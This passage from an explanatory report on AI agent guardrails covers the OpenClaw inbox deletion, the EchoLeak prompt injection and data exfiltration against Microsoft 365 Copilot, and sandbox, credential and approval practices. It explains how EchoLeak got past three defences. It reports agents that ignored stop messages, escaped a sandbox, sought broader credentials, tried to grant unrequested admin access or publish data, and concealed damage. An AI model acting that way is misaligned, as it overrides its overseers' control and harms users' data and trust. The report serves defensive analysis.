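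The messages failed for a different reason. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* relays other users' comments that OpenClaw's code recognised a plain "stop". Yue's messages all contained other words. OpenClaw version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list of stop phrases it recognises. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the choice of phrases suggests a connection. Her 6:01 message should now work, although "Stop don't do anything" may still not match.

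In every version before 2026.3.1, people without authorisation could also trigger the stop phrases, according to GitLab's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), so a stranger who could message the agent might have halted its work.

The agent apologised and wrote the approval rule into its memory file. Tom's Hardware notes that this file survives compaction. However, an agent can still disregard a rule in its prompt, as the experiments on summarised histories showed, so it would be safer for the delete command itself to require approval.

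Yue attributes the incident to compaction, but no independent investigation has confirmed this. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she said that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out. Wang and colleagues' re-creation of the incident, described in the previous section, makes compaction a plausible explanation.

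### EchoLeak and a reply that sent data out

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim Security's account:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot.
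2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains confidential data.
4. The employee's software tries to load the image, and the request carries the data to the attacker.

Microsoft had three defences against parts of this attack, and all of them failed.

| Defence | Why it failed |
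|---|---|
| A classifier for injected instructions | The email was worded as a request to a colleague |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | It didn't recognise one way of writing links |
| A list of sites that the chat page could contact | A Microsoft service on the list passed the request on |

The attack didn't need Copilot to send an email or call any other tool that changes something. Displaying the answer caused the harm, so a check on proposed tool calls would have had nothing to block at that point. The retailer's overnight summaries could have the same problem, although the batch job has no tools. If staff read the summaries on a page that loads images automatically, a planted note might get the model to put private data from its prompt into an image address, and loading the image would send that data out. Displaying the summaries as plain text would prevent this.

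Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips this type of link and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft has reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Keeping these messages out doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it also prevents Copilot from using a supplier's message to answer a question about an order.

The data theft in EchoLeak was a controlled demonstration by researchers, although Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a real-world exploit. Microsoft said no attacker had used the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

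### Human approval in use

Records from both companies suggest that frequent permission prompts can weaken security. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had given standing approval to every command beginning with "python". This approval allows almost any action, since a Python program can delete files or send data.

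People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they think it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading them. For the retailer, a single list each morning of unusual refunds, each shown with its order total, might therefore work better than a prompt for every refund, though neither company has tested this.

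Human approval can also follow an automatic check. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. It also stopped an attempt to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software, which would have destroyed training jobs. Anthropic selected these examples to illustrate successes, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

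Yue objected within minutes, but noticing the problem wasn't enough because her messages went to the agent that was causing the damage. A stop button has to act on the process or its credentials, so that it works regardless of how the agent interprets the message.

### Sandboxes, credentials and undo

A sandbox limits the damage an action can do, even if nobody recognises the action as harmful. OpenAI could therefore let 9,280 of 10,000 actions run without review. This figure doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented, because most of those actions were probably harmless. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox for their routine work before loosening the reviewer's policy.

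In these records, OpenAI's long-task model found a technical flaw that let it out of its sandbox, while users created the way out themselves with the "python" rules. In EchoLeak, the list of approved sites worked as designed, but one approved service would fetch any address it received. The retailer should therefore check whether each service its agent can contact could forward data elsewhere.

Limited credentials can reduce the harm from a mistake that other checks miss. During OpenAI's replay test, the model tried without good reason to log in to computing resources that belonged to other employees, but failed. Limited credentials work only if the agent can't obtain broader ones. Anthropic describes an agent that began searching the computer's settings for other access tokens after a login error. In another case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant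 full administrative control. The classifier blocked the attempt, but an agent account without permission to grant administrative rights would have prevented the change without the classifier.

Read access should also be limited. Copilot couldn't send email, but its ability to read everything the employee could was enough to allow a leak.

Auto mode doesn't check edits inside a project because version control makes bad ones easy to undo. Publishing is harder to undo. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted, but other participants in the project had already used them. The retailer could delay refunds until the morning and cancel the bad ones, but it couldn't recall an email containing three customers' records.

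Both companies present their guard models as supplements to containment. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommends using the mode in isolated environments, and OpenAI describes Auto-review as a complement to good sandbox design.

### Failures that nobody reports

Some failures leave the victim little evidence. ShadowLeak, another attack researchers demonstrated in 2025, used a planted email to make ChatGPT's research agent send private data from a Gmail inbox to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and computers might have had no record of it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of real victims. But when only the provider has the relevant logs, a customer can't independently confirm that nobody used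 such a flaw.

Incidents also become public for reasons unrelated to how common they are. Yue posted about hers, and it became news because of her job. The AI Incident Database (2026) added an entry nearly four months later, based on a single press report. A retailer whose agent paid out a false refund would have little reason to disclose it, so counting public incidents can't show which failures happen most often.

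An agent's own explanation is weak evidence too. Windows Central reports that a Replit coding agent destroyed a customer's work in 2025 and then tried to conceal what it had done. OpenClaw's apology was more candid, but it was still model-generated text, not a log of what the software did. Investigators need the record of tool calls and results, and after compaction they need the original history as well as the summary.

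Published miss rates aren't enough to estimate how often guardrails fail in deployment, because the number of failures also depends on how often agents attempt dangerous actions. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions would let one through about every 5,900 actions if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, but about every 59,000 if one in 10,000 is. Neither company's post reports what share of actions in its own traffic are dangerous, and that share might be very different for a coding agent than for an agent that issues refunds.
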